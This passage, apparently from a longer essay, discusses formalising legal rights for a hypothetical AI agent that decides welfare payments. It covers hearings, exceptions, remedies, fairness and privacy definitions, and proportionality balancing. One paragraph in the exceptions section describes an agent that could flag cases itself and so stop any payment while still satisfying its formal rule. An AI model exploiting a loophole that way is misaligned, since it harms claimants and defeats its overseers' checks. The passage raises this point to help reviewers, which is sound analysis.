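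New York's procedure was very close to the rule for the welfare agent. The agent's claimants get 14 days instead of seven, and an official decides every case even if the claimant doesn't ask, but like New York's recipients, they can reply only in writing. The Court found that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. An agent that provably followed its rule would therefore have violated the rights of claimants in New York.

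The Court required a hearing, but not a full trial, before payments stop. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it weighed the interests again and allowed disability benefits to stop before a hearing. The table lists the elements of the *Goldberg* hearing.

| Element | Does it become a predicate on events? | What the predicate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the stop | Yes: a hearing took place earlier in the same case | Whether the hearing was a meaningful one |
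| Timely notice | Yes, once someone fixes the number of days | Whether this claimant needed longer |
| Adequate notice | No; the nearest substitute is a letter with certain contents | Whether she could understand the case against her |
| Oral argument and evidence | Yes: she had the chance to speak to the official who decided | Whether the official listened |
| Questioning adverse witnesses | Mostly: the official offered her the chance | Whether she was able to use it |
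| A lawyer, if she brings one | Yes: nobody excluded her lawyer | Whether she could afford one |
| Decision based only on the rules and the hearing evidence | Partly: every item that the decision cites is in the hearing record | What else influenced the official |
| Stated reasons and evidence | Yes: the decision has both | Whether the reasons are good, or the real ones |
| Impartial decision-maker | No; the nearest substitute is an official who took no part in the original determination | Any other source of bias |

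The judgment doesn't set a number of days either. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule that seven days was always too short, but said that fairness might require longer in some cases.

Regulators later settled much of what the judges had left open. *§ 205.10 Hearings* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a rule for state welfare programmes, requires hearings that meet the *Goldberg* standards and defines the difficult terms. "Timely" means that the agency mails the notice at least 10 days before it acts. "Adequate" means a written notice that includes the intended action, the reasons for it, the specific regulations supporting it, and how to ask for a hearing. An "impartial" official is one who was not directly involved in the initial determination.

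These definitions are nearly ready to formalise, and they come from people with the authority to choose them. But they are narrower than the words they define. For example, an official with a monthly target for closing cases would count as impartial.

The Code of Federal Regulations also has a rule for what happens when a claimant asks for a hearing before her notice period ends. With a few exceptions, her payments continue until there is a decision after the hearing. This calls for one more operator. "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at this entry or some earlier one, and φ has been true at every entry after that. The guarantee becomes:

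$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{stop}(c) \rightarrow \neg\big(\neg\,\text{ruling}(c)\;\text{since}\;\text{request}(c)\big)$$

So the payment must not stop while a request is still waiting for a ruling. If she wins, the agency will need another formula to keep the payment going. *Reelay* defines "since" this way, as do Hublet and colleagues. The table of operators in *Maris* reverses the two statements' roles, so an engineer who copied the formula without checking could end up with a different rule.

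### Exceptions and their ranking

Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Goldberg*, partly because the government would have to keep paying people who were on the rolls through deliberate fraud until they had a hearing. Actual regulations handle such cases through exceptions. *Notice* (2026), in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), covers Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It normally requires the agency to give 10 days' notice before acting. The agency may give only five days' notice if it has facts indicating probable fraud and has verified them, if possible, through secondary sources. If it has facts confirming that the beneficiary has died, it can send the notice as late as the day it acts.

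The welfare agency could adopt similar exceptions, and add a longer period for claimants who are seriously ill:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1:&\quad \text{(any case)} \Rightarrow \text{wait 14 days}\\
r_2:&\quad \text{verified evidence of fraud} \Rightarrow \text{wait 5 days}\\
r_3:&\quad \text{serious illness} \Rightarrow \text{wait 28 days}\\
r_4:&\quad \text{confirmed death} \Rightarrow \text{wait 0 days}
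\end{aligned}
\qquad r_4 > r_3 > r_2 > r_1
$$

These rules are defeasible, which means that a rule's conclusion stands unless a higher-ranked rule defeats it. The highest-ranked rule whose condition is true of the case determines the outcome. A seriously ill claimant whom the agency suspects of fraud gets 28 days, because r₃ ranks above r₂. If the agency then receives a death certificate for her, r₄ applies and the wait falls to zero. If the certificate turns out to be for somebody else with the same name, r₄ no longer applies and she has 28 days again.

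In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but a fact that triggers a legal exception can. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) therefore recommends non-monotonic logic, which allows conclusions to be withdrawn, for the Act's exceptions. Ferrigno and colleagues want to use defeasible reasoning for conflicts between fundamental rights as well, with proportionality analysis to decide which right prevails.

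Once someone has ranked the rules, they can go into the temporal formula. Each possible wait has its own clause, which also requires that no higher-ranked rule applies. For instance, the five-day clause covers cases with evidence of fraud but no serious illness and no confirmed death. If the clauses were joined with "or" without these extra conditions, a seriously ill claimant suspected of fraud would satisfy both the 28-day and five-day clauses, and the agent could choose the shorter wait. The agent could also apply the 14-day clause to a seriously ill claimant whom nobody suspects.

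The exception for death depends on the agency's information, which may be wrong. Lawniczak notes that the AI Act similarly requires a provider to take corrective action if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't conform, whether or not it actually does. Logics of belief can represent this, but for the welfare agency a predicate about records, such as "a death certificate is on file", is simpler. A mistaken match can still stop a living claimant's payment without violating the formula.

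An exception that is too broad can leave the guarantee with almost no content. Suppose the agency replaces the fraud rule with one that lets the agent stop a payment at once, without notice or a human decision, if the case has a high-risk flag:

$$\text{stop}(c) \rightarrow \text{once flag}(c)\;\vee\;\big[\text{the original requirements}\big]$$

If the agent can set the flag itself, it can stop any payment by flagging the case first. The original requirements are still in the formula, but the agent can satisfy the "or" through its easiest option, so the proof still succeeds without protecting anyone from the agent. The Medicaid exception is much tighter, since it keeps five days of notice and requires facts. A reviewer can learn a lot by checking who can make each exception's predicate true. A death certificate comes from a registry outside the agency, but the flag comes from the agent the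 rule is supposed to limit.

### Nationality and benefit law as programs

Programmers have been encoding statutes with exceptions for decades. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues, 1986) turned a large part of the 1981 Act into rules that a computer could run. Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. The program works backwards from the conclusion, looking for facts that satisfy each condition, and can show the user which rules it applied. It showed that a computer could execute a real statute, with its cross-references and nested conditions, fairly directly. A person still had to judge vague conditions such as "good character".

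The Act presumes that an abandoned newborn meets the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". The program handled such exceptions through negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This is reasonable for a presumption in the child's favour, but it could be dangerous in the welfare agency, because the agent might conclude that a claimant had not asked for a hearing when her letter had not yet been scanned.

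Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, takes a stricter approach. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) designed it so that lawyers and programmers can work through a statute together, writing the code beside the legal text. A Catala program computes a value from a general rule and its exceptions. If two unranked exceptions apply to the same case, the program reports an error instead of choosing one, so it would expose a clash like the one between fraud and serious illness. They proved that the core steps of translating Catala into executable code are correct, though the reading of the statute still depends on the lawyers. They also encoded the French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation.

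Both projects mainly dealt with rules that determine a person's status or an amount of money. Nobody can violate the definition of a British citizen, so the program didn't need to represent a broken duty. An agency that stops payments sometimes breaks its duties, and the law has rules for what the agency must do next.

### The duty to restore a payment

*Procedures* (2026) in the eCFR contains several such rules for Medicaid. The agency must reinstate services until a hearing is decided if it acted without the required advance notice, the beneficiary requests the hearing within 10 days of receiving notice of the action, and the action wasn't simply an application of law or policy. If the beneficiary wins, the agency must promptly make corrective payments back to the date of its mistake.

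Temporal logic by itself represents these duties badly. A temporal formula divides traces into those that conform and those that do not. After a wrongful stop, a trace in which the agency repays everything the next day is a violation, and so is a trace in which it never repays anything. Adding the duty to restore doesn't help. Write w for "the agency wrongly stops the payment" and r for "the agency pays the arrears". Then

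$$\text{always}\,\neg w \;\wedge\; \text{always}\,(w \rightarrow \text{eventually}\;r)\;\;\equiv\;\;\text{always}\,\neg w$$

The added duty makes no difference, because any trace without a wrongful stop satisfies it automatically.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has an operator for what ought to be the case, so it can keep the duty separate from what actually happens. But its standard version breaks down on precisely this kind of rule. A duty that arises from the violation of another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why such duties cause trouble. Here is his paradox in the welfare case, with O for "it ought to be that":

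$$
\begin{aligned}
(1)&\quad O\,\neg w &&\text{The agency ought not to stop the payment wrongly.}\\
(2)&\quad O(\neg w \rightarrow \neg r) &&\text{It ought to be that, without a wrongful stop, it pays no arrears.}\\
(3)&\quad w \rightarrow O\,r &&\text{If it does stop the payment wrongly, it ought to pay the arrears.}\\
(4)&\quad w &&\text{It stopped the payment wrongly.}
\end{aligned}
$$

All four statements are reasonable. The second only forbids the agency from paying arrears to people who lost nothing. In standard deontic logic, if p ought to be the case, and it ought to be that p implies q, then q ought to be the case. So (1) and (2) give O¬r, which means the agency ought not to pay the arrears. But (3) and (4) give Or, which means it ought to pay them. Standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory duties, so the four statements are inconsistent. Any conclusion then follows from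 them, including that the agency has a duty to stop everyone's payments.

The standard logic still fails if the conditionals are rewritten. If (3) becomes O(w → r), the contradiction disappears, but the new statement follows from (1), as does "it ought to be that, if the agency stops the payment wrongly, it fines the claimant". If (2) becomes ¬w → O¬r, it follows from (4) alone, because its condition is false. In English, none of the four statements follows from the others, and a good formalisation should preserve that.

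The most widely used repair treats a conditional duty as a basic notion, written O(r | w) and read as "given w, r ought to be the case". This means that r is true in the best of the situations where w is true. The possible situations are ranked from best to worst: no wrongful stop and no arrears, a wrongful stop followed by arrears, and a wrongful stop with no arrears. The agency ought not to stop the payment wrongly, because the best situation of all has no wrongful stop. If it does, it ought to pay the arrears, because the best remaining situation has them. The two duties no longer conflict, but the logic needs an extra rule for when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. The dyadic deontic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which Lawniczak uses for the AI Act, distinguishes ideal from actual obligations for this purpose.

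Another repair is to give each duty a date. Until 18 March the agency has a duty not to stop the payment, and after wrongly stopping it, the agency has a duty to restore the payment. This suits the welfare case well, since restoration always comes after the mistake. It works less well for Chisholm's original example, in which a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he is going, he ought to tell them so, and if he is not going, he ought not to tell them that he is. Here he has to decide what to tell them before he fails to go.

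The duty to restore is a remedy for a stop that remains unlawful, so the specification should not treat it as another exception, which would make the stop lawful. Otherwise, the agency could stop any payment it liked and pay the money back later.

An engineer can keep the prohibition and the remedy as separate formulas and check each one. The remedy should have a deadline, for example that the agency pays all arrears within 10 days of finding a wrongful stop. The engineer also has to check the remedy in a different model of the system, one where payments can stop wrongly, perhaps through a batch job that bypasses the action gate. If the gate works and nothing bypasses it, the model contains no wrongful stops, and the remedy holds trivially even if nobody has written any software for repaying people.

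### Duties in the AI Act

Lawniczak examined how many of these features occur together in the AI Act. The Act contains obligations, prohibitions and permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations, duties specific to certain parties, conditions about belief, time limits, exceptions and vague terms, often several in a single sentence. Some of its contrary-to-duty obligations fall on a different party from the one at fault. For instance, if a body that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that supervises it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Similarly, in the welfare case, the agent may cause the wrongful stop, but the agency has to correct it.

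Lawniczak encoded parts of the Act in the proof checker Isabelle. The software proved that an example system was prohibited under Article 5, and it found a counterexample when she removed one of the necessary facts. Predicates such as "has the purpose of distorting behaviour" were inputs, so a person would still have to decide whether they were true of a real product. The dyadic logic also handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations correctly. A duty to inform the authorities about a system that doesn't comply follows from the encoding, and the software confirmed that the rules were consistent. The same file declares a predicate called "kill_everyone", presumably to check that the rules don't imply a duty to kill everyone.

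Duties of particular parties were harder to formalize. Lawniczak tried a "see to it that" logic with time and obligation, but the software could not find a model to show that the logic was consistent, probably because all the logic's models are infinite. A simpler alternative, with a separate obligation operator for each type of party, worked only in models with at most two possible worlds. A more flexible version worked only in models with one world and had difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations.

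The experiments did not cover time limits, exceptions, beliefs or vagueness. The welfare rule needs time limits and exceptions even without the duty to restore a payment, so an engineer would currently have to combine several logics to specify it and check separately that the parts fit together.

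## Rights with competing definitions: equality, privacy and balancing

The rule about notice, a waiting period and a decision is fairly easy to formalise because people mostly agree on what its words mean. Equality and privacy each have several precise definitions, which require different things of a system. For qualified rights, judges weigh interests case by case. An engineer can write and prove a formula for any of these, but someone must first choose a reading of the right, and that choice can determine who loses a payment.

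### Four definitions of equal treatment

Suppose the welfare agent flags claimants for suspected undeclared income, and an official then reviews each case. Researchers commonly use four definitions of equal treatment.

| Definition | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity (or statistical parity) | Flag the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | Wrongly flag the same share of those without undeclared income in each group (the false positive rate), and overlook the same share of those with it (the miss rate) |
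| Equal predictive value | Be right equally often in each group when it flags someone |
| Individual fairness | Treat similar claimants similarly; in a strict version, changing only a claimant's religion or sex never changes the result |

Individual fairness compares people with one another. The other definitions compare rates between groups, and they usually conflict.

A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, brought the conflict to public attention. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its high-risk scores were correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were true and that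 the first followed from the second. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates.

The derivation is short. Take a group of N claimants in which a share p have undeclared income. Let m be the agent's miss rate and v its predictive value. The agent correctly flags pN(1 − m) people. They make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags pN(1 − m)(1 − v)/v people. Dividing by the (1 − p)N claimants without undeclared income gives the false positive rate:

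$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same predictive value (v) and miss rate (m) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or the agent catches nobody. Here are two groups of 1,000 claimants, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both, the predictive value is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
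|---|---|---|
| With undeclared income | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Without undeclared income | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A claimant with nothing to declare is four times as likely to face an investigation if she belongs to group 1. The agency could require a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, which allows only 25 wrongful flags in group 1. If the agent still catches 400 people there, its predictive value in that group rises to 94%, so officials have reason to trust a flag more for one group than for the other. If the predictive value instead stays at 80%, the agent can flag only 125 people in group 1 and misses 80% of that group's claimants with undeclared income.

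Demographic parity makes the conflict worse. If the groups have different base rates, an agent can combine equal error rates with demographic parity only by flagging people with and without undeclared income at the same rate, which is no better than a lottery. A lottery still fails equal predictive value, because its flags are right 50% of the time in group 1 and 20% in group 2, so the only agent that can meet all three criteria is one that flags nobody.

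Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They require calibration, which means that of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, about 30% really have undeclared income. They also require that the average score of people without undeclared income, x, is the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people with it, y. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

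$$p = (1-p)\,x + p\,y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this equation only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Replacing the agent with human officials would not remove the conflict, because the theorem applies to them too.

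Both results take the base rates as given. If the agency has audited group 1 more heavily in the past, its records may show more undeclared income there even if the true rates are equal. A proof based on those records would have the same error.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination and does not adopt any of the four definitions. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. It does not require intent (*It's complicated*, 2025) and, apart from narrow exceptions, cannot be justified (*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, 2025). Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. The American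 terms are disparate treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination (*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The strict version of individual fairness comes closest to a ban on direct discrimination. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it as

$$\forall x\;\forall s_1, s_2:\; f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2)$$

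where s is the protected characteristic and x is everything else the system knows. The formula treats "everything else" as separable from the characteristic, which can fail. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A tester who changes only the sex on her application creates a pregnant man. The software may reject him too, and so pass the test. More generally, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) points out that treating similar people similarly presupposes agreement on who is similar.

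The formula also allows indirect discrimination. An agent that flags everyone in one postal district satisfies the formula for ethnicity, because the agent does not use ethnicity. If most of the district's residents belong to one minority, the flagging still disadvantages that minority.

The definitions based on rates can reveal that disadvantage, but they do not settle whether it is unlawful. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that a practice is not indirect discrimination in EU law if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. In the example of the two groups, a court might ask whether checking tax records before flagging anyone would have prevented most of the wrongful flags, which the 20% and 5% rates do not show. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) states that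 statistical parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) makes the same point about fairness metrics in general, since courts consider all the circumstances of a case, but regards the metrics as valuable for finding risks. They do seem valuable for this, because indirect discrimination is hard to notice from a single case, and a claimant who knows the two error rates has some evidence to bring to court.

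Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose the claimants belong to two equally large ethnic groups, each with equal numbers of men and women, and the agent flags all the men in the first group and all the women in the second for investigation. It has flagged half of each sex and half of each ethnic group, so it satisfies demographic parity for sex and for ethnicity, but not for the four groups formed by combining them.

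### What fairness verifiers have proved

Most verifiers for neural networks check individual fairness. This is a hyperproperty, meaning that it relates multiple runs of the network, so they can't check it by running the network on one input at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the usual solution, which is to duplicate the network, give the copies inputs that match except for the protected characteristic, and check whether the outputs can differ. This turns a comparison between two runs into an ordinary property of one larger network.

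*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) uses a constraint solver to check whether neural networks are fair, dividing the possible inputs into regions to make the problem manageable. Zhang and Sun report that, of the 25 networks in that evaluation, the verifier found 19 unfair, was inconclusive on six, and proved none fair.

*FairQuant* (2024) measures the share of possible inputs that a neural network treats fairly. For a region of inputs, it computes one range that contains every output for one value of the protected characteristic, and a second range for the other value. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, everyone in the region gets the same result regardless of the characteristic. If they lie on opposite sides, the network treats everyone in the region unfairly. Otherwise, the program splits the region and checks each part. It found violations in all 32 networks tested and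 certified between 19% and 99.8% of the inputs as fair, depending on the network.

The largest of these networks had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six inputs. *FairQuant* certified 97.6% of its input space in under two minutes. This percentage counts all possible combinations of inputs equally, so the unfair 2.4% could contain hardly any real defendants or a great many.

More recent work tries to produce fair networks rather than just check them. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) adjusted networks so that they provably treated 100 randomly chosen people, and everyone similar to them, consistently. They could measure but not prove the effect on the full datasets, where the average share of people whose result depended on a protected characteristic fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

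Zhang and Sun start with a network that is provably fair but not very accurate, then train it using a method meant to preserve fairness. Their simplest example of a fair network gives everyone the same answer, which shows how little individual fairness requires by itself. Their trained networks, with 124 hidden neurons, had no fairness violations on the test data and were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Their theorem about training updates covers the expected effect of those updates, so it does not guarantee that every trained network is fair, although they describe the fairness as guaranteed.

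*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons on census data. The verifier certified 87–89% of the people in the sample when only the protected characteristic could vary. When the other inputs could also vary slightly, by up to 0.1, it certified only 22% and 27%. The verifier does not yet handle attention, the central mechanism of today's language models.

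As a language model, the welfare agent is far outside the range of these results, partly because of its size. The verifiers also assume that the protected characteristic is a separate input, but a claimant's religion may appear in a case file through her name, her holidays, or a letter from her imam, and nobody has precisely defined what the same file would contain if she had a different religion.

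Demographic parity and the other group definitions also require a probability distribution over the population. The survey describes verifiers that compute bounds on the relevant probabilities, including one by Boetius and colleagues (2025) that repeatedly splits the input space. Such a proof holds for the population the engineer assumed, which may differ from next year's claimants.

### Four ways to formalise privacy

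The definitions of privacy conflict less than those of equality, largely because they concern different things.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for computer security. It requires that secret information have no effect on what a particular observer sees. For any two traces of the system:

$$\forall t_1, t_2 \in \mathrm{Tr}(S):\; \mathrm{pub_{in}}(t_1) = \mathrm{pub_{in}}(t_2) \rightarrow \mathrm{pub_{out}}(t_1) = \mathrm{pub_{out}}(t_2)$$

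Here pub_in and pub_out are the inputs and outputs that the observer is allowed to see. Suppose the agency pays a claimant's rent directly to her landlord but must keep her medical file secret from him. If a medical reassessment ends the payments, the landlord sees a change that depends on the file, so the agency has violated noninterference in the ordinary course of its work. Engineers therefore add exceptions for permitted disclosures, and each exception requires a judgement about what the landlord may learn.

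Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows some influence but limits it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and let M be a program that publishes randomised results. For every set of results R:

$$P[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R]$$

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one person from the results. For example, in an older survey technique, each claimant privately tosses a coin before answering whether she has undeclared income. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with undeclared income says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The agency can still estimate the overall rate, but no single answer proves that a claimant has undeclared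 income. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up.

Differential privacy suits statistics but is useless for the decision about a claimant's own payment, which has to depend heavily on her data. It also doesn't stop anyone from using published statistics to draw conclusions about her. If a survey shows that most taxi drivers in a town have undeclared income, a taxi driver there will attract suspicion whether or not she took part.

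Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Markovich and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who discloses their HIV status on a dating app, which does not permit the app to tell an employer or an insurer. Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated the theory into temporal logic. Their formulas describe who sends what kind of information about whom, and the roles of everyone involved. Some norms permit a message and others restrict it, and a message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one permitting norm and all the restricting ones. For the welfare agency, one restricting norm might be

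$$\text{always}\;\big(\text{send}(\text{agency}, b, \text{diagnosis}) \rightarrow \text{assessor}(b) \wedge \text{once consent}\big)$$

This is a safety property, and an action gate could enforce it in much the same way as the rule on notice. The logic handles inference through a fixed list of rules for which facts someone can work out from others, such as a postcode from an address. A language model can make inferences that the list does not cover, such as guessing a pregnancy from changes in a claimant's spending.

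Markovich and colleagues represent privacy as a set of rights about what other people can know. In their notation, E_a means that a sees to it that something is so, K_b means that b knows it, ◇ means "it is possible that", and O_{c→a} means that c has a duty to a. If φ is a fact about claimant a, her control over it is a claim against company c:

$$O_{c \to a}\,E_c\,\Diamond\,E_a\,\neg\Diamond K_b\,\varphi$$

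The company must make it possible for the claimant to ensure that b cannot find out φ. A separate formula gives her a right to transparency, under which the company must let her know whether b has access to φ. Another covers people who cannot keep everything to themselves, such as someone who depends on a carer. It follows the philosopher Beate Rössler in allowing the claimant to forbid the carer to tell others what he has seen or to comment on it.

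In this logic people can know only true things, so spreading a false diagnosis would not count as a violation. The logic also doesn't count a guess as knowledge, even one that is very probably right. Markovich and colleagues leave context out of this first version, so the formulas cannot express the difference between the dating app and the employer. They offer the logic as a way to compare conceptions of privacy and have not used it to verify a system.

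| Formalism | Part of the right it captures | Something it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Keeping chosen information from a chosen observer | An official with access to the file reads it out of curiosity |
| Differential privacy | Taking part in statistics without exposing oneself | The agency emails the claimant's file to her employer |
| Contextual integrity | Appropriate flows of information between people in different roles | The agent keeps an unlisted inference about her and acts on it |
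| Markovich and colleagues | Control, and knowing who has access | Someone spreads a false rumour about her |

A privacy proof should therefore state which of these properties it establishes. A claimant who hears that the agency's system is "provably private" would probably expect protection against everything in the right-hand column.

### Proportionality and *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Judges usually decide whether an authority may limit a qualified right by applying a proportionality test. In its common form the test has four steps:

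1. The measure has a legitimate aim.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. Its benefits justify its burden on the right.

Necessity looks the most mathematical. Let A be the set of available measures, e(a) how effective measure a is, and h(a) how severely it limits the right. Then measure a is necessary if

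$$\forall a' \in A:\; e(a') \ge e(a) \;\rightarrow\; h(a') \ge h(a)$$

A solver could check this instantly, given numbers for e and h. But the result also depends on A. If the agency lists only "stop the payment" and "do nothing", stopping will pass the test, since doing nothing recovers no money. Adding "reduce the payment by a tenth", which a lawyer for the claimant would suggest, might change the result.

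The interests weighed against a right can also be unclear. Lewis and colleagues find it uncertain how authorities should balance AI innovation against fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act. They note that the Act's legal basis includes both data protection and the internal market. For most other rights, they expect protective measures will have to be proportionate to the aim of letting AI systems circulate freely in the EU.

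Courts in the United States also decide what procedural guarantees require by weighing competing considerations. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether George Eldridge should have had a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. It weighed three factors: the private interest, the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure together with the probable value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

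The Court decided that a hearing after benefits were cut off was enough. Disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, did not depend on financial need, and the decisions relied largely on doctors' reports, which a claimant could answer in writing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

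Some judges and economists read the three factors as a cost–benefit test. An additional safeguard is due if

$$\Delta q \cdot L > C$$

where Δq is the reduction in the probability of a wrongful stop, L is the claimant's loss from a wrongful stop, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose a hearing costs $50 and lowers the probability from 5% to 3%. For a claimant who would lose $3,000, the hearing is worth $60 and the agency must hold it. For one who would lose $2,000, it is worth $40 and the agency may refuse. Strangely, the claimant with less to lose may also be the poorer one, for whom $2,000 is the rent.

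The Court did not calculate anything like this, and it distrusted the available figures. The rate at which reviewers reversed the agency ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. An engineer who wanted a value for the risk of error would have to choose a number in that range, and that choice might well decide the outcome.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has gone furthest in writing the last step of the proportionality test as mathematics. His weight formula compares a right i with a competing principle j:

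$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

I_i is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I_j is how important the measure is for the competing principle. W_i and W_j are the abstract weights of the right and the principle. R_i and R_j are how reliable the factual assumptions are on each side. Alexy grades interference as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the competing principle prevails if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the legislature has discretion.

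Suppose the agency wants to stop payments immediately to save public money, and assume the abstract weights are equal and cancel out. Stopping a claimant's only income is a serious interference and the facts are certain, so the numerator is 4 × 1. The saving is moderately important and the estimate is plausible, so the denominator is 2 × ½. The result is 4, and the claimant's right prevails. The agency's lawyer would call the interference moderate, because the claimant can appeal, and the saving serious and certain. The result would then be (2 × 1) / (4 × 1) = ½, and the agency would win.

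The choice of scale can also change the result. Suppose the interference is serious but the facts about it are only plausible, while the saving is moderate and certain. With Alexy's values, the two sides tie at 2. If "serious" had the value 3 instead of 4, the claimant would lose, 1.5 to 2. Alexy defends the doubling because he thinks a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference deepens. He may well be right, but that doesn't establish that the factor is exactly two.

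Critics mostly attack balancing itself. Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges weigh them arbitrarily or by habit. He also argued that rights lose their special force once they become one value among others. Another objection is that the competing interests can't be measured in a common unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such weighing to asking whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy.

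Alexy replies that people can give good reasons for calling an interference light or serious. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes lightly with their freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking are serious, and hardly anyone would say the reverse. His reply is persuasive for easy cases, and the formula helps readers see which judgements a court has to defend. But he intended the formula to lay out an argument, and it cannot supply the grades of seriousness. A proof that software computes W correctly would verify the multiplication but would not settle disagreements over those grades.

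### Open texture and changing interpretations

Even a rule that involves no balancing can be unclear in some cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park. It plainly applies to an ordinary car, but people can reasonably disagree about roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

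The term "notice" in the welfare rule works the same way. A letter that the claimant signs for is clearly notice, but a message in the agency's app may not be if she has pawned her phone. A predicate must be either true or false, so the engineer decides in advance whether the message counts, perhaps without realizing it. Hart warned that fixing a rule's meaning this way gains certainty by prejudging cases that nobody yet understands. A formula could return "unclear" and leave such cases to an official, but the engineer would still have to define which cases are unclear.

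Courts also change what a text means. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights called the European Convention a living instrument that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions. It held, with Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice dissenting, that birching a teenager, then a lawful sentence on the Isle of Man, was degrading punishment. Critics often object that evolving interpretation binds states to obligations they never accepted. Defenders usually answer that states accepted both the treaty's broad terms and a court to apply them.

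Social security law has an example close to the welfare agent. The Convention guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over "civil rights", and for decades it was unclear whether this covered state benefits. The Court applied the guarantee to a dispute over health-insurance benefits in *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), and extended it to welfare assistance in *Salesi v. Italy* (1993). An engineer who formalised the Convention in 1985 might reasonably have left out welfare hearings. By 1993 that specification would have been wrong, even though the treaty's relevant wording had not changed and every proof was still valid.

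### Three options for a designer

When the definition of a right is disputed, a designer can prove that a system protects a minimum core of the right, prove that the procedure people use to balance it is followed, or adopt one definition for the proof and state who chose it.

**Proving a minimum core.** Let R₁, …, R_k be the sets of behaviour that the competing readings of a right permit. The core rules out only what every reading forbids, so it permits

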